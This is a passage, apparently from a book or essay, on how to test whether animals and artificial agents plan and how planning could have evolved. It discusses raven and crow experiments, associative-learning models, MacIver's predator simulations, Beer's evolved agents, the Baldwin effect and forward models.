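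### A learner that cannot imagine the future

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, put a simulated learner through the same experiment. The learner stores two kinds of number. One, v(S→B), is the estimated worth of doing B when it meets stimulus S. The other, w(S), is the worth that S itself has acquired. If doing B leads to a new stimulus S′, which has an inborn value u(S′), the learner moves both numbers a fraction α of the way towards what it has just met:

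change in v(S→B) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The term w(S′) passes value backwards along a chain of events. Lind set α at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6. When a raven first exchanges a token, the value of seeing the trading partner rises from 0 to 1.2. On the next exchange, taking the token leads to something worth 1.2, so the token gains 0.24 and the partner rises to 2.16. After the ravens' 35 training exchanges, taking the token would be worth almost 6, ignoring the small amount Lind subtracted for each action.

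The learner picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to that action's v. Since v is nearly 6 for the token and 2 for the small piece of food, it picks the token about e⁴, or 55, times as often. This looks like self-control, but the learner does not represent the coming exchange.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through roughly the ravens' schedule. They chose the useful objects far more often than chance, did worse when the small food was present and the wait was long, and were almost perfect when there was no wait. The real ravens did better than the simulated ones with the stone. Lind attributes this to the birds' rich experience with people and objects, which the simulation left out. When he removed w, the simulated animals could not learn the chain of events and increasingly took the small food. Plain stimulus-response learning therefore cannot explain the ravens'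 behaviour, but a slightly richer form of association can.

His learner can also account for the results behind Kabadayi and Osvath's arguments. The token and the stone had gained their value in training, so it should do well on first trials. The ravens met the condition with no wait last, and a correct choice there led to food at once, so the condition favoured learning as well as planning.

Lind's simulation fit least well with an earlier study of bonobos and orangutans, published by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call in 2006. In one condition, two apes new to the study received food for bringing back a particular tool, without having to use it. They brought the right tool on only 2 of 16 trials, and Mulcahy and Call argued that conditioning would have produced a higher score. Lind's simulated apes did score higher. He thinks the link between tool and food was too unclear for the result to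 count for or against conditioning.

In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, a reply to other critics, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond the reach of the present senses, in activities for which the animal has no predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated learner meets this definition, although it cannot simulate outcomes or travel mentally in time. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "planning" means. In the doctoral thesis *Planning and inhibition in corvids*, Kabadayi (2017) likewise identifies planning by the effect of a decision on later outcomes in another place. This is a reasonable way to describe what an animal achieves, but it does not establish deliberation. Lind's simulation does not establish that ravens learn as his program does, either. He claims only that nobody can yet rule it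 out.

The older tests could help decide the question, because Lind's learner should fail them. In Tolman and Honzik's maze, one meal on day 11 would raise the value of only the last place before the food, so the learner would choose no better at the early turnings on day 12. In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, the value of pressing would stay high until the rat pressed again and met the consequences. An experimenter could give ravens an aversion to the food in the box and then offer them the tray. If a bird lost interest in the stone straight away, that would be hard to explain with Lind's two equations. Lind himself recommends testing animals without rewards, as devaluation studies do.

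### When every tool is a good tool

An experiment with young children supports the sceptics. Katherine Dickerson, James Ainge and Amanda Seed let the children choose between two objects. Both had good associations, but only one would solve a problem the children had seen earlier. Children under five chose at chance, although they remembered the problem. The University of St Andrews' *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?* quotes the researchers as saying that association may matter more in such choices than people had assumed. In earlier tests, a child or a raven could have succeeded by taking the most attractive object.

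Supporters and critics of animal planning then designed a harder test together, reported in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020). Crows learned that a stick worked one food device, a stone another and a hook a third. They also learned a sequence with the first device, in which they saw it with food inside, chose one of five objects five minutes later, and reached the device ten minutes after that. In the test, they saw one of the other two devices on each trial, so that the stone was right on one trial and the hook on the next. Four of the nine birds that began training reached the test. One chose correctly on nine trials out of ten, two on seven and one on three, against two expected by chance.

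A fixed liking for one tool cannot produce those scores, but Boeckle and colleagues accept that some kind of association might. The crows already knew that stones worked the second device, so a bird that remembered seeing the device could reach for the stone because it associated the two. Such a bird would still need a representation of the absent device, so the task is representation-hungry in Clark and Toribio's sense. The experiment is therefore better evidence for representation than for deliberation. As a further control, Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the device in front of the bird to see whether it then chooses the small food instead.

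Longer sequences do not remove the problem. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, crows had to use a stick to get a stone and the stone to get food. Each stage was out of sight of the others, and a second stick was available as a distraction. A crow could pass by always fetching the object it did not already have. Even if a crow did plan, that would not show that it had concepts in Kirsh's sense.

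Running models of rival explanations through the same experiments can make such disputes more precise. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* translates 28 published jay experiments, including planning experiments, into a formal language for this kind of modelling.

### Looking for the plan itself

Two systems that behave identically can differ inside, so a system would also have to show that a plan exists before the behaviour and helps to cause it. If it does, an investigator should be able to read the plan from the system's inner state before the system moves. Toto, the landmark-mapping robot that Matarić built, easily passes this test, because an investigator can identify its destination from the excited sub-network while the robot is still at its starting point.

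Besides reading the state, the investigator has to change it and see whether behaviour changes to match, because a state can accompany a choice without producing it. Exciting a different sub-network in Toto should send it somewhere else, and cutting the link between two landmarks should make it take a longer route. The match is important because damage that merely stops an animal from choosing well could have harmed its attention or memory, whereas a changed plan should produce a specific and predictable new action. Experimenters can make such changes much more easily in trained neural networks, where they can read and set every unit, than in brains.

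In people, researchers have mostly had to rely on reading brain activity. Daw and colleagues scanned players' brains during the two-step task and looked at the ventral striatum, where activity tracks the difference between the reward a person expected and the reward she got. Theorists had generally linked this signal to the habit learner, but it also reflected the planner's expectations, more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. This somewhat supports the idea that planning shares mechanisms with simpler learning. But a scanner pools the activity of very many cells, so the planner's expectations could have been computed elsewhere and sent to the striatum.

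Another test is whether a system chooses better when it has longer to think. Looking up a stored response takes about the same time however many steps lie ahead, while comparing outcomes takes longer as options and steps multiply. A system that deliberates should therefore benefit from extra time, most of all on unfamiliar problems with many branches. The extra time must not bring extra information, since a reactive system also improves if it can look around for longer. A recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, could pass without deliberating, because it may need time just to settle on a response. A planner can also fail if it has already worked out and stored its answer.

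### Showing that the ability grew

A system could pass all these tests and still leave Gershenson's question unanswered. Shakey planned, but its builders had given it a planner. To show that reasoned behaviour develops from adaptive behaviour, researchers first need a system that cannot reason at the outset. It should start with no planner, map or rules for drawing conclusions, and it should initially fail the tests that it later passes.

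Young animals can often do more without experience than experimenters expect. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, reports that chicks can go round a barrier, moving away from the thing they want, without previous experience. This ability may have evolved from simpler responses, but the individual chick did not develop it from simpler responses of its own. An ability that appears late may also be inherited, since inherited wiring can mature slowly. Whether an ability was built in is also a matter of degree, because every learner starts with some rule for learning. Lind's learner, for example, starts with a way of passing value backwards, which a critic could say is half of what a planner needs.

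Next, the system has to acquire the new ability through the simpler one. Order of appearance cannot establish this, since children walk before they reach puberty but walking does not cause puberty. Kabadayi's thesis reports that raven chicks learn to reach round barriers in much the same pattern as human and rhesus monkey infants, only faster. Birds and primates could share a sequence because the later steps are harder, not because the earlier steps produce them. Better evidence would be that training in the simpler skill speeds up learning of the later one, that errors characteristic of the simpler skill reappear in the later one, or that changing a part used by the first also changes the second.

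The most direct test is to remove the simpler ability before the later one develops. Researchers could raise two groups of identical robots and prevent one group from, say, learning to approach objects. If reasoning about absent objects grows out of approaching present ones, the deprived robots should acquire it late or not at all. Since any deprived learner may do worse in general, the experiment also needs a third group that loses an equally demanding but unrelated ability and gets the same amount of practice. Removing the simpler ability after the later one has developed shows only whether the later one still depends on it.

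A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. If robots deprived of the simpler ability still learned to reason at the usual age, that ability would not be necessary, but undisturbed robots might still reach reasoning through it. Researchers are not allowed to deprive children in this way, so with infants they have to use natural differences or brief extra training. They can run the full experiment on robots and simulated agents, and could use the same design to study evolution by selecting for the simpler ability in some simulated populations and not in others.

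| Test | What a pass rules out | What can still fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent learning | Learning only from rewarded actions | Minor rewards that nobody noticed, such as leaving the maze |
| Devaluation, with no food during the test | A stored value for the action alone | A lever that has itself become unpleasant |
| Two-step task | Simple repetition of first choices that led to a win | A learned rule linking the last result to the next choice |
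| Saving a tool for later | Learning only from immediate reward | Value that the tool gained in training |
| Choosing the tool for a device seen earlier | A fixed liking for one tool | A remembered link between device and tool |
| Reading the plan from the inner state | A system with no trace of its next steps until it acts | A state that accompanies the choice without causing it |
| Altering the plan | A trace that has no effect on behaviour | Damage to attention, memory or movement |
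| Extra time to compute | A stored response that is simply looked up | Extra time to look around or settle |
| Failure at the outset | A planner that works from the start | Inherited wiring that matures late |
| Transfer from the simpler ability | Two unrelated abilities | A common cause that improves both |
| Removing the simpler ability first | Mere order of appearance | Less practice, or general harm to the learner |

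## How evolution could produce planners

Natural selection favours planning only where planners leave more offspring than animals that react. Planning takes time, during which a predator can close in, and the brain tissue it requires uses energy. To explain how planners evolved, we need to identify environments in which the benefits of planning outweigh these disadvantages, and a series of small inherited changes that could lead from reacting to planning without leaving animals worse off at any stage.

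### When flexible behaviour pays

The most general proposal is the environmental complexity thesis, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith states in *Naturalism and teleology* (2012, first published in 1996). It holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment, meaning a varied one where different conditions call for different behaviour.

Some arithmetic shows when variety favours flexibility. Suppose the world is in one of two states, the commoner of which occurs with probability p, and an animal gains b whenever its behaviour suits the state. If it always does what suits the commoner state, it earns pb on average. If it follows a cue that is right with probability r, it earns rb, minus the cost c of the senses and nerves it needs. Following the cue is better only when

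r − p > c/b

If the more common state holds nine days in ten, an animal does better by always acting as if that state held than by following a cue that is right 85 per cent of the time, even if using the cue takes no time or energy. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, contrast Godfrey-Smith's idea with signal detection theory, which suggests that cognition exploits regularities by building in biases like this animal's.

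The thesis covers far more than planning. In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon finds support for it in bacteria. Microbiologists already treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its ecology is. But bacteria can deal with complexity by reacting to it, without planning. According to a review in Times Higher Education, the thesis also does not depend on any theory of how the machinery works. We therefore need a further argument to get from flexibility to planning.

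Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) gives an account of how evolution could produce planners, and Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* sets out its steps. The simplest control system is a detection system, which links a cue directly to a response, as when a cockroach runs from a puff of air. This is enough in a transparent environment, where an animal can directly detect the things that matter to it. In other environments, an animal may do better with robust tracking, which uses several cues for the same thing, and with response breadth, which lets one inner state contribute to several behaviours. A state with both properties in full is a decoupled representation, which stores information about the world without fixing what the animal does about it.

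Other animals are a large part of what makes an environment hostile in Sterelny's sense, because they can hide or mislead. A stalking cat keeps quiet, and some harmless flies have a wasp's stripes. An antelope that relies on one sound to detect cats will often be wrong. If it remembers that a lion is resting by the ford, it can use that memory to decide when to drink, where to graze and which way to run. Planning needs states like this memory, because an animal comparing two routes has to consider the lion without immediately fleeing.

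Deception explains robust tracking better than it explains decoupling, since an animal could combine ten cues and still connect the result to a single escape response. The argument from error also has a problem. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* argues that, where tracking and behaviour are tightly linked, Sterelny's account in its full generality commits the base-rate fallacy of judging a signal by its reliability while ignoring how common the thing it signals is. Suppose a predator is present on one occasion in a hundred, and a cue is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not the predator is there. Only about one alarm in twelve is then genuine, yet fleeing every time may still be best if being eaten is bad enough compared with fleeing needlessly. Errors alone therefore do not mean that selection will favour better tracking. The same paper finds that Sterelny's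 view can be defended where the link to behaviour is looser, given a suitable evolutionary model.

David Papineau, another philosopher, starts from means-end reasoning, which is working out how to reach a goal. *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2010) opens with a man who needs a haircut. The local barber will want to talk philosophy and the Tube will be crowded, but the weather is fine, so he decides to walk to Camden Town and to put on his shoes now. To decide this, he has to combine facts about barbers, trains and weather. A brain made of separate modules, each suited to its own problem, would need something to combine information from all of them in one choice. Papineau describes this as requiring an extra module.

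Papineau (2001) also proposes a limit on other animals in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*. He argues that they perform only actions that they or their ancestors have already used as a means to some end, while people can learn a new means by observation. The rats that stopped pressing a lever after its food had made them ill stay within this limit, because they had pressed the lever for food before. Tolman and Honzik's rats are harder to reconcile with it, because no turn had led them to food until the day before they chose well. Papineau could reply that each turn had already taken them to the next part of the maze, so whether they exceed the limit depends largely on what counts as a new means.

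These arguments identify pressures that could favour planning but do not measure them. *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, Browne's review of Sterelny's book, opens with a quotation that dismisses writing on the evolution of human cognition as speculation and invented stories. Simulation can partly address this problem by measuring how beneficial planning is under stated conditions.

### Prey that plan and prey that follow habits

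Malcolm MacIver, an engineer and neurobiologist at Northwestern University, argues that the vertebrates' move onto land about 380 million years ago favoured planning. Light travels much farther through air than through murky water, so the range of vision grew roughly a hundredfold. A fish that first sees a predator a couple of body lengths away has time only for a reflex. A pair of large nerve cells, the Mauthner cells, triggers this reflex in fish and amphibians. An animal that sees the predator from a distance has time to choose among several responses.

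Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, tested this in a simulated chase on a 15-by-15 grid. The prey had to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed refuge at least 14 moves away, while a predator hunted it from a random starting point. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It headed straight for the prey three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise.

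One kind of prey planned its moves. It knew the map and the predator's movement rules, and when it could not see the predator, it kept a set of guesses about where the predator was. Before each move, it picked one of these guesses, imagined a step, predicted the predator's reply, and continued into positions it had not yet considered. It then credited the imagined outcome to the moves that led there and started again, up to 5,000 times. With four directions to choose from at each step, 5,000 imagined positions reach only about six moves ahead.

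The other kind of prey acted from habit. It chose one of the complete routes that had brought the planner to safety, followed it to the end whatever the predator did, and became more likely to choose it again if it survived.

The first setting, an empty grid, resembled open water. The prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Survival rose with visual range, but only to about one trial in ten, judging by Mugan and MacIver's charts. Planners did not do significantly better than habit-followers at any visual range. Successful prey of both kinds ran to a wall and followed it to the refuge, a good routine that could be stored as a habit. Mugan and MacIver's earlier simulation, reported in *How sensory ecology affects the utility of planning* (2018), had produced the same wall-following and led them to predict this tie.

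For land they added obstacles that blocked both animals' view, and let the prey see any distance where nothing was in the way. They measured clutter by entropy. If a fraction q of the squares is blocked, the entropy is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Planning had its largest advantage over habit when H was between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to blocking about 8 to 15 per cent of the squares. In these patchy settings, planners survived clearly more often than habit-followers. They hid behind obstacles and drew the predator the wrong way, and their successful routes varied a good deal. Habit did as well as planning when there were few obstacles to exploit, and when about 30 per cent of squares were blocked and few routes were left.

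Mugan and MacIver then limited vision in the patchy settings to five squares or fewer. With this limit, planners did no better than habit-followers with long sight, so planning gave an advantage only with both a distant view and a mixture of open and hidden ground. Mugan and MacIver also compared the grids with measurements of natural habitats. Planning beat habit in grids whose pattern of gaps matched land, especially savanna-like ground, but not in those that matched coastal shallows or reefs and salt marshes.

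Mugan and MacIver also gave some prey a mixed controller that ran on habit in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when moving into well-connected parts, where many routes met. These prey survived about as often as those that always planned. An animal with habits could therefore gain most of the benefit of planning by doing it only at a few difficult places, which suggests how planning could have begun.

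The habit-followers were a weak comparison, though, because they could not change course when the predator did. A model-free learner could respond to the predator by storing a move for every combination of their positions. This grid has about 50,000 combinations, so it would need many chases to learn them, and in nature its first mistake might kill it. It would also have to learn again in a new landscape. These difficulties favour planning, but the simulation did not measure them. It also left out the time and energy that planning takes.

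The simulation also did not include evolution. It gave its planners their map and their knowledge of the predator, so the results concern how useful planning is once an animal can do it. Living animals only roughly fit the proposed link between planning and life on land. Reptiles have lived on land for as long as the ancestors of birds and mammals, and often have good eyesight, yet there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that small brains and the slower nerve cells of cold-blooded animals may have limited reptiles' planning. Octopuses and their relatives live in water and are among the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning, though they also have unusually sharp sight.

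Mugan and MacIver also think that planning probably began in early mammals with problems that stay the same for a while, such as finding a way round a new den by smell. An animal could plan a route once and then repeat it as a habit. On their view, patchy land would have favoured a more demanding kind of planning about things that move.

Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) announced a test with small animals in a robotic arena, run with the neurobiologist Daniel Dombeck. In the arena, which Lai and colleagues described in 2024, a robot pursued mice among adjustable obstacles and blew puffs of air at them. The mice took more varied routes, peeked round obstacles and baited the robot. The simulation would predict varied routes, but an animal can peek because it lacks information, without comparing possible futures.

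### The brain as an elaborated control system

A planner's brain has to evolve from an earlier brain. Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, treats brains as feedback control systems that evolution has elaborated. A thermostat is a simple feedback control system that measures the temperature, acts to change it and measures again. An animal's feedback loop runs through the outside world, as when hunger prompts it to approach food and eating removes the hunger.

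In *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, Cisek describes how the brain controlled approach and avoidance in fish and amphibians. One end of a forebrain region learned which stimuli should lead to approach and eating, and the other end learned which should lead to avoidance. Older circuits in the midbrain and below still controlled movements from moment to moment. The forebrain strengthened the approach circuits when a hungry animal faced something edible, and the avoidance circuits when the animal sensed danger. This basic arrangement appears to have persisted through the move onto land and afterwards.

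The forebrain, as Cisek describes it, resembles the upper layers of Brooks's robots in leaving the details of movement to older machinery. But it strengthens some of the older circuits, whereas Brooks's layers replaced their commands. It can also be changed by learning. On this account, a planner would control the same things as its ancestors, such as hunger and danger, through loops with more steps between acting and being satisfied. Pontes, who used evolving computer programs to recreate early stages in the evolution of cognition, similarly describes planning and deliberation as later additions that support the basic task of deciding what to do next. Both views explain why reactive control persists in animals that plan, but not yet how a loop that responds to one expected outcome came to compare several.

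*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) argues against treating a sequence of living animals, from lamprey to human, as a history of evolution. Lampreys and lizards are not our ancestors. They have been evolving for as long as we have since our lineages separated, and they may have lost abilities or gained others of their own. The popular picture of a reptile's brain with a mammal's brain wrapped around it is also anatomically wrong.

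*The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* concludes that the basic design of the vertebrate nervous system, from the cortex's counterpart down to the spinal cord, existed before the lamprey's lineage separated from ours. Since then the numbers of neurons and small circuits have grown enormously and some parts have changed, for instance when limbs evolved, but the general plan has stayed the same. This counts against the idea that evolution added a separate reasoning system to a finished reacting one, at least among vertebrates. It also means that we cannot simply infer the order of Gershenson's five types of behaviour, from vegetative to reasoned, by comparing living animals. However, similar anatomy does not imply similar abilities, and a large increase in the number of cells in an old structure could produce a new ability.

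### Evolving a network that tells circles from diamonds

Researchers can watch selection work by evolving small neural networks on a computer. In 1996, Randall Beer of Case Western Reserve University began evolving networks for what he calls minimally cognitive behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises questions of genuine cognitive interest. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), he analysed how the best of these networks worked.

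The agent is a circle that moves left and right along the bottom of a flat world while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses them with seven rays that spread over 30 degrees, each of which gives a stronger signal the closer the object is. The rays feed seven sensory neurons, which connect to five neurons in the middle, and these drive two motor neurons. Each neuron follows the equation

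τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is the neuron's state, τᵢ sets how slowly it changes, and Iᵢ is the input from a sensor. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, while gⱼ and θⱼ adjust how readily neuron j responds. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps each neuron's output between 0 and 1. Without input from sensors or neurons, a neuron's state decays to zero, but the five middle neurons also connect to themselves and to one another, so their activity can continue after its cause has ended.

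An evolutionary algorithm set the numbers in the equation by keeping and varying the better agents. Each agent faced 24 falling objects and scored higher the closer it ended up to circles and the farther it ended up from diamonds. In seven of 14 runs, the final average score exceeded 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent after 80 generations, and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 new trials with random starting positions.

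This agent first centres the object in its view, then sweeps from side to side beneath it. It moves similarly for circles and diamonds until its second change of direction, then returns to a circle but moves away from a diamond. Beer found that it judges mainly by width. Adding a corner to either side of a circle makes the agent avoid it, but a corner pointing down at the agent has little effect. Its seven rays give a coarse picture, and the sweeping probably exaggerates a small difference between the shapes.

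Beer tried to find when the agent decides by swapping a circle for a diamond, or a diamond for a circle, partway through its fall. He found no single moment of decision. The agent became committed, then uncommitted, then committed again, and settled only when its movement was nearly complete. Beer therefore explains the choice by how the network, body and falling object change together, without assigning a content such as "circle" to any one neuron. The agent also catches some objects that are nearly diamonds, because it encountered only pure circles and diamonds during its evolution.

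In this task the falling object is almost always in view, so an agent doesn't need to represent something absent. Slocum, Downey and Beer went further in 2000, evolving agents that could judge whether an opening was wide enough for their own bodies, tell visible parts of themselves from other objects, switch attention between several objects, and predict and remember where an object would be in order to catch it blind. An agent that catches an object it can no longer sense has a representation of it. *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, an overview of Beer's work, likewise links the cognitive interest of behaviour to how disconnected it is from the immediate surroundings.

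This kind of memory can arise gradually. A single neuron that excites itself with weight w, with τ and g equal to 1 and θ set to −w/2, can rest at s = w/2. A small disturbance from that point shrinks at the rate 1 − w/4, so the trace of a brief signal lasts twice as long with w = 2 as it would without the connection, and ten times as long with w = 3.6. Once w passes 4, that point becomes unstable and the neuron has two stable resting states, one high and one low. At w = 8 these are about 7.83 and 0.17, and a strong enough signal can switch the neuron from low to high, where it remains after the signal ends. Small inherited increases in one connection can therefore turn a lingering reaction into a lasting memory, and each increase could help an animal keep track of prey that passes briefly behind a stone.

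### When every early attempt scores zero

If researchers award points only for complete success at a hard task, every agent in the first generations may score zero, leaving no differences for selection to act on. Evolutionary roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. Beer's scoring avoided it by giving slightly more points to an agent that ended up slightly nearer to a circle.

Another remedy is to begin with an easier task. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, argue that designing robot control systems by hand becomes too difficult as they grow more complex, and that evolution should be incremental. A population that can already avoid walls might next be selected for reaching a target, and then for choosing between targets. But the researcher chooses the order of tasks, so success shows that a route exists but not that any natural lineage followed it.

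A mouse can leave offspring without planning, so the question is whether a little planning helps it leave more. In Mugan and MacIver's first simulation, prey that did no planning never survived. More planning raised survival very little among prey that saw only one square ahead, but raised it quickly among prey with longer sight. Selection for planning would thus be very weak in murky water and stronger in clear air. But every simulated prey already had a map, a model of the predator and a way of searching through possible moves. If a real animal needed all of these before any of them was useful, the bootstrap problem would apply to them too.

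### How learning can guide evolution

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan modelled a way out of that difficulty, based on an idea that James Mark Baldwin put forward in 1896, now called the Baldwin effect. The idea is that what animals learn can steer the evolution of their genes, even though they do not pass on what they have learned. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless.

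*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a deliberately extreme case in which an organism's network has 20 possible connections and helps it only if all 20 are right. One gene controls each connection, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. A population of 1,000 that relied on genes alone would need about a thousand generations, on average, to produce one organism with the good network. Reproduction would then usually break up the combination. If a child took each gene at random from either parent, a perfect organism and a random mate would have a perfect child only about three times in 1,000.

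Hinton and Nowlan let each gene take one of three forms: connection present, connection absent, or a switch that the organism can set during its life. Half the genes in the first generation were switches, a quarter were right and a quarter wrong. Each organism had 1,000 trials, and on each it tried a random setting of its switches. If it ever hit on the good network, it kept the setting. Its expected number of offspring was proportional to

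1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of trials it had left. An organism that never succeeded scored 1, and one that succeeded at once scored about 20.

An organism with one or more wrong genes can never succeed. The chance of having no wrong genes is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, so the first 1,000 organisms include about three candidates. A typical candidate has 13 switches. These have 8,192 possible settings, so 1,000 random tries find the right one about 12 per cent of the time. Some candidates have fewer switches and better odds. Across all cases, this gives a little over one success every two generations, compared with one in a thousand generations without learning.

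After that first success, selection can improve candidates gradually. A candidate with ten switches has an expected score of about 7.9. Replacing one switch with a correct gene raises this to about 11.7, because nine switches take half as long to set. Children who inherit most of a successful parent's correct genes can therefore do well even if mating has mixed up the rest. In the simulation, the wrong genes died out after far fewer than a million organisms had lived, while the version without learning never solved the problem.

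Hinton and Nowlan observed that selection put very little pressure on genes to specify the last few connections, so candidates went on learning them. A candidate with five switches finds the answer after about 32 trials and scores about 19.4, barely less than one whose genes specify every connection.

Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks to recognise patterns and found that evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. The model above suggests why. If each organism had only one trial, having some of the right genes would help hardly any of them. With millions of trials, any organism without a wrong gene would succeed early, so selection would barely favour good inherited wiring over none.

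In the case of planning, an ancestor might have inherited a good memory for places but no settled way of using it to choose a route. If some individuals learned to do so, their inherited memory would benefit them in a way it otherwise would not, and selection could then favour genes that made the learning quicker. Nobody has shown that planning evolved this way. The organisms in the model recognise the good network when they find it, and Hinton and Nowlan say that the ability to recognise success or improvement must come first, so an ancestor would have needed it too. An animal that registers relief on reaching cover has this ability for escape routes, but it is less obvious how an animal would recognise that it had reasoned well.

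Hinton and Nowlan also say that the Baldwin effect matters mainly where partial versions of an ability bring no benefit. Where partial versions already help, as the self-exciting neuron's memory might, evolution can improve the ability step by step without the effect. They doubt that the highly simplified simulations available to them could settle which of these cases is typical in biology.

### Born competent and born to learn

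The same model raises the question of what evolution should leave to learning. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher, and Jackie Chappell, a biologist, both at the University of Birmingham, addressed it in 2005 in *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots*. Species are precocial if their young are capable soon after birth or hatching, like horses and domestic chickens, and altricial if their young are helpless, like crows and humans. It is puzzling at first that many of the best problem-solvers have helpless young.

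Sloman and Chappell explain this by what the genes can specify. A foal that must run with the herd within hours cannot wait to learn how, and it runs on much the same kind of ground as its ancestors did, so evolution can supply the skill nearly complete. Evolution cannot do this for skills that depend on objects and materials an animal's ancestors never met, but it can supply ways of exploring and playing. It can also supply mechanisms that store the useful pieces of behaviour the young animal discovers and combine them into larger ones. What the animal learns early then changes what it can learn later.

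They apply the distinction to skills more than to whole species, since one animal can have both kinds. A human baby sucks without instruction but takes years to learn to use tools. Evolution has largely supplied the chick's untaught detour round a barrier. A crow might show the same outward behaviour by combining things it learned while playing.

If an animal had a stock of pieces it could recombine, it could also find new means to its ends, the ability that Papineau denies to non-human animals. A crow that has learned to pull with sticks and to bend soft material could combine the two to make a hook, even if it had never used one. Testing whether a particular crow had done this would require a record of everything it had handled since hatching.

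The Baldwin effect turns learned skills into inherited ones, but only for features of the world that stay the same long enough. Hinton and Nowlan distinguish it from the more familiar argument that learning is useful because some things are unpredictable. Both pressures can act on the same animal. Selection could build in the general structure of space, which does not change, and leave the animal to learn where the obstacles are and what the local predators do. Such an animal would inherit much of what it needs for planning but could not plan a route until it had explored.

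## Running the body's predictions without moving

An animal may already have part of a planner in the machinery that controls its fastest movements. Signals from the eyes, skin and joints take time to reach the brain, and commands take time to reach the muscles. Suppose a hand moves towards a cup at one metre per second and the signals about its position arrive a tenth of a second late. By then the hand is ten centimetres past the position they indicate. A brain that relied on these signals alone would brake too late and knock the cup over.

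A forward model, an inner predictor of what the senses will report after a given movement, gets round the delay. It works from the latest sensation and a copy of the command on its way to the muscles, so it does not have to wait for the movement to happen. If s(t) is the sensation at time t, u(t) the command and F the forward model, then

ŝ(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t))

e(t+1) = s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1)

The hat marks a prediction, and e is the prediction error. The controller steers by ŝ until the real sensation arrives, and learning can then adjust F to make e smaller. The error also helps an animal tell its own effects from outside events. When the eyes turn, the whole scene shifts as F predicts, but a shift without a command means that something else has moved. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, note that even insects have forward models, and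 suggest that such circuits could explain how thought first became detached from the present surroundings.

The proposed step from moving to thinking is short. Let P be the agent's policy. If the agent holds back the movement and gives P the predicted sensation in place of a real one, then

u(t+1) = P(ŝ(t+1))

ŝ(t+2) = F(ŝ(t+1), u(t+1))

and so on. This is off-line use: the agent runs a mechanism made for present action while it holds movement back, and so tries out possibilities.

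The proposal also eases the bootstrap problem for planners. A forward model improves fast movement even in an animal that never plans, and an animal that can stop a movement it has begun to prepare will avoid some accidents. Selection could therefore have favoured both abilities before they were combined. However, the loop alone predicts only what the agent was already going to do, because P supplies every command. To compare options, the agent also needs something that proposes actions P would not choose.

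### Simulation, emulators and shared circuits

Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University, set out his simulation hypothesis in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002). He assumes that the brain's motor areas can prepare an action without carrying it out, that its sensory areas can become active much as they do in perception but without an outside stimulus, and that preparing an action can trigger the sensory activity the action would normally cause. That activity can prompt the brain to prepare another action, producing a chain of imagined acts and perceptions.

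Hesslow considers the evidence for simulated action and simulated perception quite strong. In one experiment, blindfolded people walked to familiar places and later imagined the same walks, and each person's imagined walk took about as long as the real one. In another, moving a hand and imagining moving it both raised activity in the areas that prepare movement, but only real movement activated the primary motor cortex, which controls the muscles. Some later studies found activity there during imagined movement too, though it was probably weaker. Patients whose brain damage made them ignore one side of what they saw also ignored that side in imagination. When they pictured a familiar square from one end, they described only the buildings on their right, and when they pictured it from the other end, they described the buildings they had just left out.

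Hesslow acknowledges that the assumption that preparing an action calls up its consequences has less direct support, although the whole theory depends on it. His best illustration is a 1949 experiment by Tolman and Henry Gleitman. Rats explored a T-shaped maze with food in a dark box at the end of one arm and in a light box at the end of the other. The experimenters then gave them electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rats went straight to the light box, although they had never received a shock in either arm. Hesslow suggests that a rat began to prepare the turn towards the dark box, that this called up the sight of the box, and that the resulting fear stopped the turn. Lind's associative learner would not have preferred either turn, just as it would keep pressing a lever for food that had lost its value.

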